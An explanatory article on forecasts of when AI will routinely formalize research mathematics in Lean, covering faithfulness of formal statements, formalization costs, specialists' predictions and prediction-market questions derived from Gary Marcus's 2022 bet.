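# Forecasts of routine AI formalization of research mathematics, and what its timing means for AI strategy

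## What would it mean for AI to formalize research mathematics routinely?

Formalizing mathematics means rewriting it in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step. For decades people did this slowly by hand and finished only a small number of major theorems. AI systems now do much of the work. Since at least 2019, AI researchers, mathematicians and participants in forecasting markets have tried to predict when AI systems would do it routinely.

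The timing matters outside mathematics too, because software that checks mathematical proofs can also check proofs that a program behaves as specified. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the nonprofit that develops the proof software Lean, argued in Asterisk that AI with this skill could make it possible to prove theorems about very complex programs, including programs written by AI. Some people who worry about advanced AI want that ability early.

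Forecasters have used the same few words for quite different achievements, so the terms need some care.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proofs in mathematical journals mix prose with symbols and leave many steps to the reader. A formal proof spells out every deduction, from axioms to conclusion, in a fixed language. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Several exist, including Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

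Take a small theorem: for two real numbers that are not negative, the square root of their product is at most their average. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, use it as their first example. In Lean, with a short proof, it can look like this:

```
theorem root_le_average (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    Real.sqrt (x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
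  apply Real.sqrt_le_iff.mpr
  constructor
  · linarith
  · nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two real numbers, names the assumptions that neither is negative (`hx` and `hy`), and gives the conclusion after the last colon. The rest is the proof. Its first line uses the fact that a square root is at most a number exactly when that number is not negative and its square is at least the quantity under the root. `constructor` then separates the two things left to show. `linarith` and `nlinarith` are tactics, small programs that search for a proof of an inequality, and `nlinarith` is given the hint that (x − y)² is never negative. On paper, a mathematician would just write "square both sides". An author who has no proof yet can put `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning, and a finished formalization must contain no `sorry`.

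Tactics can have bugs without doing harm, because the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, checks whatever they produce. Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a well-known conjecture. The disproof exploited a programming error in Lean's kernel, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the error was reported (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which has its own machine-checked proof of consistency (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The hope is that a bug in one checker will not be in the next (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Kernel bugs are a real but shrinking risk, and most problems with formalized papers have other causes.

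The fact about square roots in the example comes from Mathlib, the main community library of formal definitions and theorems for Lean. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. As of July 2026, it contained 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

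### The three jobs in formalizing a paper

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text, both statements and proofs, into formal language. A person or AI formalizing a paper must state its definitions and theorems faithfully, fill in the steps its author skipped, and formalize any earlier mathematics it relies on that isn't already in a library.

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the original theorem means. The kernel cannot check this. It compares a proof with the formal statement in front of it and has no access to what the mathematician had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, makes a good trap:

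```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (_ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

A formal statement that two primes exist whose sum, minus n, is zero can be misread as saying that the primes add up to n. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every n from 6 upwards. The proof is valid, but the result is worthless. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading example of this kind, and six kernels accepted it.

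The same thing has happened by accident. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem of number theory, that defined "prime" so that no number qualified. The theorem was therefore true only in the sense that there were no primes to which it applied.

A misstatement that is too weak can pass Lean's check, but one that is too strong to be true tends to be noticed because it can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

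The flaw in the Goldbach trap is in a single line. Research papers are harder to audit because their theorems rest on long chains of definitions. According to the Xena post, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A reader who wants to check that the statement is right has to go through the definitions in that code.

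A formalization can differ from the paper without being wrong. Formalizers generalize a definition so that a library theorem applies, or add an assumption the paper leaves implicit. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 such differences between Lean projects and their sources. Somebody has to judge whether the result is still the same theorem. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and asks the original author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the ground that only the author knows which one was intended.

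The steps that a published proof skips can be a large share of the work of formalizing it. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, 2026) formalizes a one-page proof that omitted its last, easy deduction, which took about 53 of the formalization's 240 lines. By DeDeo and Duede's count, a 2023 proof in additive combinatorics with seventeen labelled statements became at least 910 separate declarations in Lean. Sometimes the missing step is a real gap in the argument, like the one that the AI pipeline of *Beyond the Library* (2026) exposed in a published computer science proof.

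Given a faithful formal statement of a theorem, an AI system may prove it in a different way from the paper and leave the written argument untested. DeDeo and Duede give the toy example of a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. The proof supposes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one, and concludes that the result is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and Lean accepts a correct proof of it, but that doesn't make the flawed proof valid.

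Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that the solution is correct. Both groups can be right, because a mismatch between the two proofs would not make the theorem false. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation in general is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result applies to a procedure that must handle every possible text, so it does not limit how often AI can translate ordinary papers correctly.

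Papers are harder to formalize when their prerequisites have not yet been formalized. The union-closed proof was short partly because its formalizers had already built the theory of sumsets it uses. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians had written and audited each formal statement, so the models had to supply the proof and any missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended more on the ability to build this missing material than on the branch of mathematics.

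One way around the problem is to declare earlier results as axioms. The *Beyond the Library* pipeline did this, labeling the results it assumed, and produced checked proofs for seven papers, only two of which needed no axioms beyond Lean's own. This is reasonable, since human referees also take cited theorems on trust, but the other five proofs establish their theorems only if the assumed results are true.

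### What the work cost people

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the familiar pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, part text and part computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years until, according to Hales (2024) in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, they were exhausted and quit. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), records that Hales announced a project in January 2003 to formalize the proof. An international team finished it in 2014, having verified a 300-page text and three computer programs. The formalization took about half a million lines and an estimated 20 work years, or over 20 according to Szegedy (2019) in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*.

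During the project's 20 work years, Hales rebuilt the mathematics as well as translating it. Until shortly before the end, he found that a week spent improving the proof did more for the project than a week spent formalizing it. The team formalized one part in Isabelle and the rest in HOL Light, then translated the statement of the Isabelle result into HOL Light by hand. The proof therefore depended on that translation being faithful, and Hales calls it the weakest link of the whole project.

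The Liquid Tensor Experiment went faster, taking about twenty contributors nineteen months. On December 5, 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, asked for a formal check of one of his own difficult proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it on July 14, 2022 (dates from Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*).

A common measure of this labour is the de Bruijn factor, the size of the formal text divided by the size of the original. Formalizers usually compress both files first so that layout doesn't distort the ratio. According to Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, a factor of 4 is typical and 10 is not unusual, though their own formalization had a factor below 1. Research papers can have much higher factors. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) reports factors of roughly 13, 21 and 25, and *Formalising Ordinal Partition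 Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports 20 or more for one proof, but both counted lines, which is a cruder method. The factor varies with how terse the original is, how much the library lacks and how wordy the formalizer is.

When AI writes a formalization, its length is no longer a good measure of the labour involved. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalizing a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines, or nearly 1,900 per page.

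### Four levels that forecasts confuse

"AI will formalize research mathematics" can mean any of these:

1. AI formalizes one famous theorem, with special effort.
2. AI formalizes any paper whose prerequisites are already in a library.
3. AI formalizes any paper at all, and builds the missing prerequisites itself.
4. A formal version is the normal companion of a new paper.

Formalizing a single famous theorem shows what is possible when resources hardly matter. People formalized the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and in 2026 AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Such successes are weak evidence about whether AI can formalize the next thousand papers. Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, since they expect a formalization's value to come from reuse.

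Papers whose prerequisites are already formalized are a much broader target, and a practical one. Liehr and colleagues offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what Mathlib provides. How many papers qualify depends on the field as much as on the AI. Taylor describes how one mathematician, with AI help, put the core of the theory of Banach lattices, a branch of analysis, into a library within two months. Every later paper in the area then became easier to formalize. Even with the same model, a forecast at this level can come true in one specialty well before it does in a neighbouring one.

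Arbitrary papers are harder to formalize because the system has to write the definitions and proofs missing from the library, and get the definitions right without a curated version to rely on. Loose claims are also most misleading here, because a system that assumes the earlier results as axioms instead of proving them should be classed one level lower.

The last level depends on habit as well as ability, because authors have to want a formal version and journals or readers have to expect one. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, compares Lean with the typesetting program LaTeX, which was unpopular when it appeared in 1978 and is now standard. He told the Simons Foundation that Lean would become as common in a few generations. That could happen much sooner. Taylor counts more than a dozen colleagues who have verified their papers since March 2026. The levels also may not be reached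 in order. Formal versions could become normal in a field with a good library before any AI can formalize an arbitrary paper from outside that field.

Only the third and fourth levels count as routine. Routine formalization means AI turns most new research papers into checked formal proofs on request, with little human help and at an ordinary cost. A system can fall short on any part of this definition without it being obvious, so a claim or forecast should include the price, an account of the human help and a measure of how faithfully the formal proofs match the papers.

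The price of formalizing even a single paper can vary a lot because models often spend millions of tokens (the units of text that users pay for) on a word-for-word translation that cannot work, according to *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*. Taylor uses "autoformalization" only when the AI writes the code with little human input, and "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements. Many reports of success do not distinguish between the two.

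Faithfulness is the easiest of the three to leave out. In the tests of *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) from twenty optimization papers faithful. That still leaves about one unfaithful item per paper, and whether the paper's formalization is acceptable depends on whether that item is a side remark or the main theorem. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. By the Xena post's count, the code for around 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a public collection of AI-formalized papers, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to check whether the statements match the originals.

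## What did mathematicians and specialists predict, and on what grounds?

Before large language models, forecasts of AI formalization gave dates from the 2030s to 2050. From 2024 on, most forecasters who gave a date chose one near 2030. The forecasters had very different achievements in mind, and hardly any of them said what formalization would cost or how much human help they would allow. Most made their predictions in talks, interviews and essays, without the written rules of a public bet or a forecasting market.

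### Urban's bets

Josef Urban, a computer scientist, spent the 2000s and 2010s applying machine learning to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs automatically. He tested them on the library of Mizar, a proof assistant that dates from the 1970s, and on Flyspeck, the HOL Light library from the Kepler project. In December 2013 he told Muehlhauser, in *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, that provers could already prove 40% of the top-level lemmas (those stated separately in a library, not as steps inside a proof) in Mizar and 47% of those in Flyspeck. He predicted 80% for both within 20 years, on the same hardware and the same library versions, which excluded gains from faster chips or from adding many easy lemmas.

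The next year Urban turned this into bets, on a slide headed "Betting (putting money where my mouth is)" in his Paris talk *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*. He restated them in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora* (Urban 2022) as 60% of the lemmas in 10 years, 80% in 20, and, within 25 years, a computer parsing half the top-level statements in master's-level textbooks with the correct formal meaning.

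None of these bets is about formalizing research. A program can win the lemma bets by proving statements that people have already put into formal language. The textbook bet requires translating only statements, and textbook mathematics is more settled than that in new papers. Urban went further in the interview, calling machine understanding of most mathematical textbooks "quite reachable within 20 years". That would include filling in the steps that authors leave out.

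His reasons were mostly about data. A prover with access to a whole library has too many facts to try, so his systems learned from earlier proofs which facts were likely to help with a new lemma. Each proof they found became training data for the next round. He thought machine reading of textbooks had stalled because it lacked paired formal and informal texts, a big enough store of background facts, and provers strong enough to fill the gaps between an author's sentences, but that all of this was changing. Once some texts had been formalized, the extra data would improve the provers, which would help formalize more texts, and the process "might snowball faster and faster".

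In the mailing-list exchange *Talk on Formal Verification*, Urban (2016) called one such bet "just a wild guess" based on success rates at the time, the speed of recent progress and ideas that nobody had tried yet. He had also warned Muehlhauser that AI predictions tend to come true later than expected, and that 20 years is not long in a field where a single project can take 20 person-years.

By 2022 Urban counted the 60% bet as won, three years early. The exact figures for Mizar, which he supplied to Rute (2024), were 58.4% with no human help and 75% when people chose the relevant facts for the prover. The unaided figure is close to 60% but strictly falls short. For the textbook bet, he could point to a 2018 experiment in which neural networks translated LaTeX sentences into Mizar. The best network reproduced about 66% of the test statements exactly, and 48% of those that did not overlap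 with its training data. The experimenters had generated the LaTeX from Mizar, so it was much more regular than the text of a real textbook. Urban still added to his slide that the textbook bet "may be faster than I expected".

In 2016, Urban declined to predict when a machine would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, leaving such predictions "to the Singularity crowd". In 2021, he bet on a formal proof by 2050, with human help. In *Clarification of Skepticism*, Urban (2021) pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero's jump from no knowledge to superhuman play, but admitted that this was much more speculative than his percentages. In his 2022 slides, he repeated the 2050 date, with "conservative?" beside it, and allowed until 2070 for a proof that a machine finds entirely by itself.

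### Forecasts after the olympiad results

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, together came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed four mathematicians around that time. (The write-up is undated but mentions OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024.) Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, thought AI was "pretty close to being able to formalize an awful lot of human mathematics". Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expected formalization to be useful for developing proofs within about five years. He imagined explaining a paper's proof to an assistant that would help formalize it.

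Tao's forecast is more modest, since the author is still there to explain things. Borcherds set no date and didn't say whether "an awful lot" included mathematics whose prerequisites were missing from the libraries. The write-up includes little argument for either forecast. Both men expected formalization well before AI could do research alone. Borcherds thought AI doing research alone was roughly ten years away, and Tao thought it very unlikely within three or four.

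In September 2025, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich gave a much fuller argument in *The Shape of Math To Come*. He begins by complaining that proofs in his field, analytic number theory, run to scores of pages in which one wrong minus sign can ruin the main theorem. He would like a computer to check them, but he could not even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean because it lacked the definitions.

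He did not think better chatbots would remove the need for formal proofs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, an argument with 1,000 independent steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being entirely right, or about 0.004%. Even if a model wrote a hundred papers a day and only one was bad, he would still have to find that one.

His plan, "quasi-autoformalization", uses four AI agents. The first breaks a proof into small steps, the second translates the steps into Lean with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the third tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. The fourth diagnoses failures and sends the work back. A mathematician can step in whenever that is quicker. He was therefore forecasting a large saving of labour rather than routine formalization.

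Kontorovich had seen AlphaProof do the third job. In May 2025 he tried it on a small fact about the Riemann zeta function, that its absolute value is at least 1 close to the point 1. Any number theorist would call this immediate from a theorem already in Mathlib. AlphaProof, which by his account had trained only on school olympiad problems, produced a long and barely readable proof that Lean accepted. It also tried to disprove every statement it received, and refuted what Kontorovich called "embarrassingly many" of his own, usually because he had left out an assumption. Searching for disproofs is a useful check on translation, but it doesn't catch statements that are true but too weak.

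Christian Szegedy had argued for autoformalization in 2019 and was leading the work on Gauss, Math, Inc.'s formalization agent, when he told Kontorovich that wrong definitions hardly mattered. He argued that mathematicians have always repaired their definitions as they used them and would do the same with formal ones. Kontorovich disagreed and wanted to take personal responsibility for every formal statement. The dispute matters for timing because Szegedy's approach could go as fast as the machines do, while Kontorovich's needs a person to read each statement.

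Kontorovich wrote that, with sustained AI help, Mathlib could be big enough for "many core areas of mathematics" within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, and later for specialized fields. He defined a "formalization factor" as the time it takes to discover and formalize a result, divided by the time it takes to discover it and write it up in LaTeX. He put it at perhaps 10 or perhaps 100. Once it fell below 1 in a field, he expected nearly everyone there to switch to formalizing their work without being told to, as mathematicians had switched to LaTeX around 1990. This timeline is much shorter than the few generations he later mentioned to the Simons Foundation.

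### Can a formal library catch up with mathematics?

This forecast rests on a simple model in which new mathematics grows exponentially at rate δ and formal libraries grow exponentially at rate ε. As far as Kontorovich could tell, δ was larger. If that continues, formalization will never catch up.

Write M₀ for the amount of mathematics today and L₀ for the part of it that is in formal libraries. After t years, the formal share is

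```
L/M = (L₀/M₀) · e^((ε − δ)·t)
```

When ε is smaller than δ the exponent is negative, and the share shrinks even though the library gets bigger every year. When ε is larger, the library catches up after

```
T = ln(M₀/L₀) / (ε − δ)
```

years. Kontorovich put no values on the rates. The ones below are invented for illustration, with δ fixed at 0.04, or about 4% a year.

| ε | Library growth per year | Catches up if 1% is formal today | Catches up if 10% is formal today |
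|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | never | never |
| 0.12 | 13% | 58 years | 29 years |
| 0.50 | 65% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.96 | 161% | 5 years | 2.5 years |

In the top row, a share of 1% falls to 0.6% after fifty years. In the other rows, a starting share ten times larger only halves the time to catch up, because that time depends on the logarithm of the starting share. The growth rate matters much more. To catch up in 5 to 10 years, the library would have to grow by between 30% and 160% a year, depending on the size of the gap.

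Figures from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, suggest that mathematics is not growing faster than the library of formalized mathematics, Mathlib. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), he reports that Mathlib had 2.25 million lines by April 2026, after 8.5 years of work. ItQ grew by an average of 265,000 lines a year, or about 12% of its final size. Mathematics would have to double every six years to keep up, which seems too fast.

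Even with the correction, Kontorovich could still be right to be pessimistic about unaided formalization. If people add a steady 265,000 lines a year, the library grows linearly. After another 8.5 years, that would be only 6% growth a year, and the percentage would keep falling. Anything that grows exponentially, however slowly, would eventually overtake the library.

Automation can break that pattern because the number of lines no longer depends on the number of volunteers. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss expanded a formalization about the densest packing of spheres from 70,000 lines to about 200,000 in two weeks, adding as many lines as Mathlib gains in half a year on average. Rammal, Patel and colleagues built a system that wrote a library of more than 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. In 2013, Urban guessed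 that the whole world produced 10,000 to 20,000 top-level lemmas a year.

Counting lines overstates progress, however. Kontorovich had an AI formalize the proof that √2 is irrational, and it wrote 140 lines, although Mathlib already had the theorem and a single citation would have been enough. Only code that later work can build on should count towards L, and Kontorovich made polished, maintainable code part of his first condition. AI also speeds up the writing of new mathematics, so δ doesn't stay at 0.04. The new papers widen the gap unless they come with Lean proofs.

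The model may also overestimate the backlog. According to a slide in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, Mathlib is fewer than 1,000 definitions short of full coverage of modern research. At ten definitions a week, adding them would take about two years. But the last definitions are likely to be the hardest, and definitions only let people state theorems. Proving them still requires formalizing all the earlier results the proofs use.

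### The argument over Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard knew how hard such definitions could be. When he wrote his grant proposal in 2023, formalization projects usually covered a few hundred pages at most, and a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to two or three thousand. He therefore proposed to formalize only the part of the proof from after the 1980s and to assume the older theorems.

Math, Inc. announced Gauss in September 2025. According to *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), the company aimed to "massively accelerate formalization efforts". By its own figures, its projects grew from 3,500 lines in June 2025 to 25,000 in September and about 200,000 in February 2026, a 57-fold rise in eight months. Extending that trend by another eight months would give a project of about 11 million lines in October 2026. However, three data points that a company chose from its own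 record are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one included a lot of human preparation.

In his April 2026 talk, Buzzard described a tempting extrapolation. A team at Meta had just formalized a 700-page combinatorics textbook in a week, for about $100,000. At that speed, formalizing a 3,000-page proof would take just over four weeks, so he could stop work until 2028 and let the machines finish.

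He didn't believe it, because companies choose examples that look impressive and that their software can handle. He pointed out that in every recent success, the definitions were already in Mathlib or took a line or two to write. The sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions is very hard to prove, but the special object it uses, the Leech lattice, is just the lattice generated by 24 explicit vectors. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs objects such as Shimura varieties and their canonical models, which Mathlib lacked and which need careful planning. Even Riemannian manifolds, a much more standard notion, had taken the Mathlib community many months.

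So he set the autoformalizers two challenges. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, from a 150-page paper published in 1977. Mathlib had the definitions needed to state the theorem but lacked the objects used in its proof. The other was only to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, which every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses.

Buzzard had also tested an AI by asking it for the definition of Hilbert modular forms. Its first version was wrong, the second was less wrong after he complained, and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. A more optimistic reading is also possible, in which the AI was improving with each complaint and lacked a critic. A colleague had asked him the day before how one might automate his part of that conversation.

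Buzzard concluded that he "cannot really see a path" to all of Fermat by 2029, though AI optimists would promise it within a year. In Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, also from 2026, he allowed that a tool might emerge within five years that could quickly finish the formalization, and he wondered whether autoformalization would one day "eat the literature". The optimists were right about Fermat. Anthropic had a complete formal proof that September, as Buzzard reported in *FLT* on Xena.

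His evidence about missing definitions extends beyond Fermat's Last Theorem. For *The Annals Challenge*, on Xena, his team formalized statements from around 20% of the papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They had to add many new definitions to Mathlib just to state the results, without proving them.

### Forecasts without dates

Other specialists writing in 2026 avoided giving dates. Jeremy Avigad, who directs a new American institute for computer-aided mathematics, wrote in March that AI "will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can" (*Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad 2026). He meant both formal and informal proving, and gave no forecast for the formalization of papers.

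Avigad drew part of his evidence from the sphere-packing project, which a group of mostly early-career researchers had run since 2024. Math, Inc. helped them openly in November 2025, then stopped communicating and finished the main result in secret. Avigad considered this a real achievement, but one that depended on almost two years of human planning. He called the formal proof on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem.

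The rest of his case came from ordinary written proofs. In February eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, which they had already answered in unpublished proofs of about five pages each. Google DeepMind's Aletheia answered six correctly. Less than four years earlier, AI had almost no ability to prove theorems. In August he wrote a more hopeful essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, where he argued that such successes obscure a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics.

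Rémy Degenne was more cautious in *Can We Accelerate Formal Mathematics with AI?*, his talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. He said large parts of research mathematics were still out of reach because nobody had formalized their prerequisites. He asked whether AI could help the libraries catch up with recent research, but his abstract leaves the question open.

Patrick Shafto, who runs a programme on AI and mathematics at the American defence research agency DARPA, gave tentative dates for two milestones in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (2026). His timeline has AI reaching the level of Fields Medals in "2026?" and of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in "2027-2028?". He listed challenges for large-scale autoformalization, such as the steps that authors leave out, but gave no dates for it.

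### What the forecasts rested on

The grounds for all these forecasts fall into four types, and most people mixed them.

Some forecasters extrapolated from human effort. Buzzard's 2023 plan is the clearest case, and Urban warned of slow progress on the same basis. This method works well as long as people do the formalizing. The sphere-packing team estimated that it needed six more months to finish the eight-dimensional case with existing tools. The AI system Gauss then formalized the harder 24-dimensional case in two weeks, starting from the original paper.

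Kontorovich, Buzzard and Degenne worried most about gaps in libraries. Their evidence was concrete and useful for identifying which theorems were out of reach and which fields would probably be formalized last. It was much less useful for predicting a date, which also depends on how quickly AI learns to write good definitions. In early 2026 there was little evidence about that beyond anecdotes like the one about Hilbert modular forms.

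Avigad and Kontorovich both relied on the rising ability of the models. Kontorovich noted that no AI could earn a point at the 2023 olympiad and that several claimed gold two years later. This evidence is limited because it came mostly from problems where definitions weren't an issue. Olympiad problems are elementary to state, and Buzzard noted that the same was true of the three of the ten February questions that AI had also formalized. Forecasters who looked at model ability and forecasters who looked at libraries could therefore both be right about the present and still expect very different things.

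Better provers also make translation easier, and more translated text makes better provers. In Kontorovich's model, ε increases as the library grows, so progress looks slow for years and then very fast. Anyone who expects this feedback loop should distrust linear extrapolation and give a wide range of dates. Urban described the loop clearly and still chose 2050 for Fermat's Last Theorem, although he suspected that was conservative.

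He also reasoned, wrongly, that machine reading needed a large collection of paired formal and informal texts. Buzzard thought much the same in 2023, when there were millions of lines of Lean code, compared with billions of lines of Python, and no "Rosetta stone" of paired statements. By 2026 AI was formalizing textbooks even though there was still no Rosetta stone, so a forecaster who waited for that data to appear would have reacted too late.

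In the table, years marked "about" are the date of the forecast plus the number of years its author gave.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What AI would have to do | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban to Muehlhauser, 2013 | Most textbooks by about 2033 | Understand textbook mathematics and fill its gaps | Feedback, new data |
| Urban, 2014 | 80% of lemmas in two libraries by 2034 | Prove statements that people have formalized | Past success rates |
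| Urban, 2014 | Half of master's-level textbook statements by 2039 | Translate statements, without proofs | Feedback, new data |
| Urban, 2021 | Fermat by 2050 | Formalize one famous theorem, with human help | Rising AI ability |
| Borcherds to Epoch AI, about 2024 | "Pretty close", no date | Formalize much of existing mathematics | Little stated |
| Tao to Epoch AI, about 2024 | Useful by about 2029 | Help an author formalize a paper | Little stated |
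| Kontorovich, 2025 | Libraries for many core areas by 2030–2035 | Extend libraries, with human help | Library gaps, rising AI ability |
| Buzzard, April 2026 | No visible path to all of Fermat by 2029 | Formalize one famous theorem and all its prerequisites | Library gaps, human effort |
| Buzzard to Science News, 2026 | Possibly a tool for Fermat by about 2031 | The same, quickly | Speed of AI progress |
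| Avigad, March 2026 | Better than people "soon" | Prove theorems, formally or not | Rising AI ability |
| Degenne, 2026 | No date | Formalize the literature up to recent research | Library gaps |

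## What did public bets and prediction markets say?

Unlike most of the specialists' forecasts, public bets and forecasting questions come with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true. The best-known public questions about formalization are based on a one-sentence prediction published in 2022 by Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, that AI would still be unable to formalize arbitrary proofs in 2029. Forecasters thought from the start that he was probably wrong, and by August 2026 those on one site gave AI a 96% chance of succeeding. But later versions of his test differ so much that a system could pass one and fail another.

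### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range and reliability of a human mind, by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Four were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The fifth was to "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three, and in June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

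He had adapted the list from criteria that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. Other people soon put up money on Marcus's side. According to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), the pool had reached $500,000 by June 3, but Musk had not replied.

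Marcus argued that AI does well on common cases, where it has plenty of data, and badly on rare ones. His main example was self-driving cars, and his reasons had little to do with mathematics. He thought seven years might not be enough to invent something better and get it working outside the laboratory. If he was right, the word "arbitrary" is what makes the fifth test hard. A system that formalized most papers but failed on the unusual ones would fit his argument. He never said how many failures he would allow.

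Within weeks, commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten found other problems. One noted that people generally can't formalize arbitrary proofs either. Another pointed out that many published proofs are wrong or lack key steps, so converting any of them on demand would take "a very high level of mathematical insight". Read literally, "arbitrary" even covers published proofs of false theorems, which nobody can formalize. Anyone who wanted to settle the question had to replace "arbitrary" with a number or leave the decision to a judge.

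### Two questions about 2029

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, put all five tests on Metaculus, a site that combines participants' probability estimates. Five months before the release of ChatGPT, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) reported that Metaculus forecasters already thought Musk would probably win.

The Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* uses Marcus's wording and is about whether AI will have this ability before 2030. The forecast was 90% in January 2025. At another point around that year, the median of 127 forecasts was 85% and the mean was 74.8%, so a minority must have given much lower probabilities. On August 11, 2026, the forecast was 95.8%, with 140 forecasters.

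A probability for "before 2030" can be roughly converted into a date. Suppose the event, if it hasn't happened yet, has the same chance of happening each month. Then 95.8% over the 3.4 years from August 2026 to the end of 2029 implies even odds by about May 2027 and a 73% chance by the end of that year. The assumption is crude, and some of the remaining 4% may be doubt about how Metaculus will judge the question rather than about AI. Still, someone who expected the ability to arrive in late 2029 could hardly be 95.8% sure that it would arrive before 2030.

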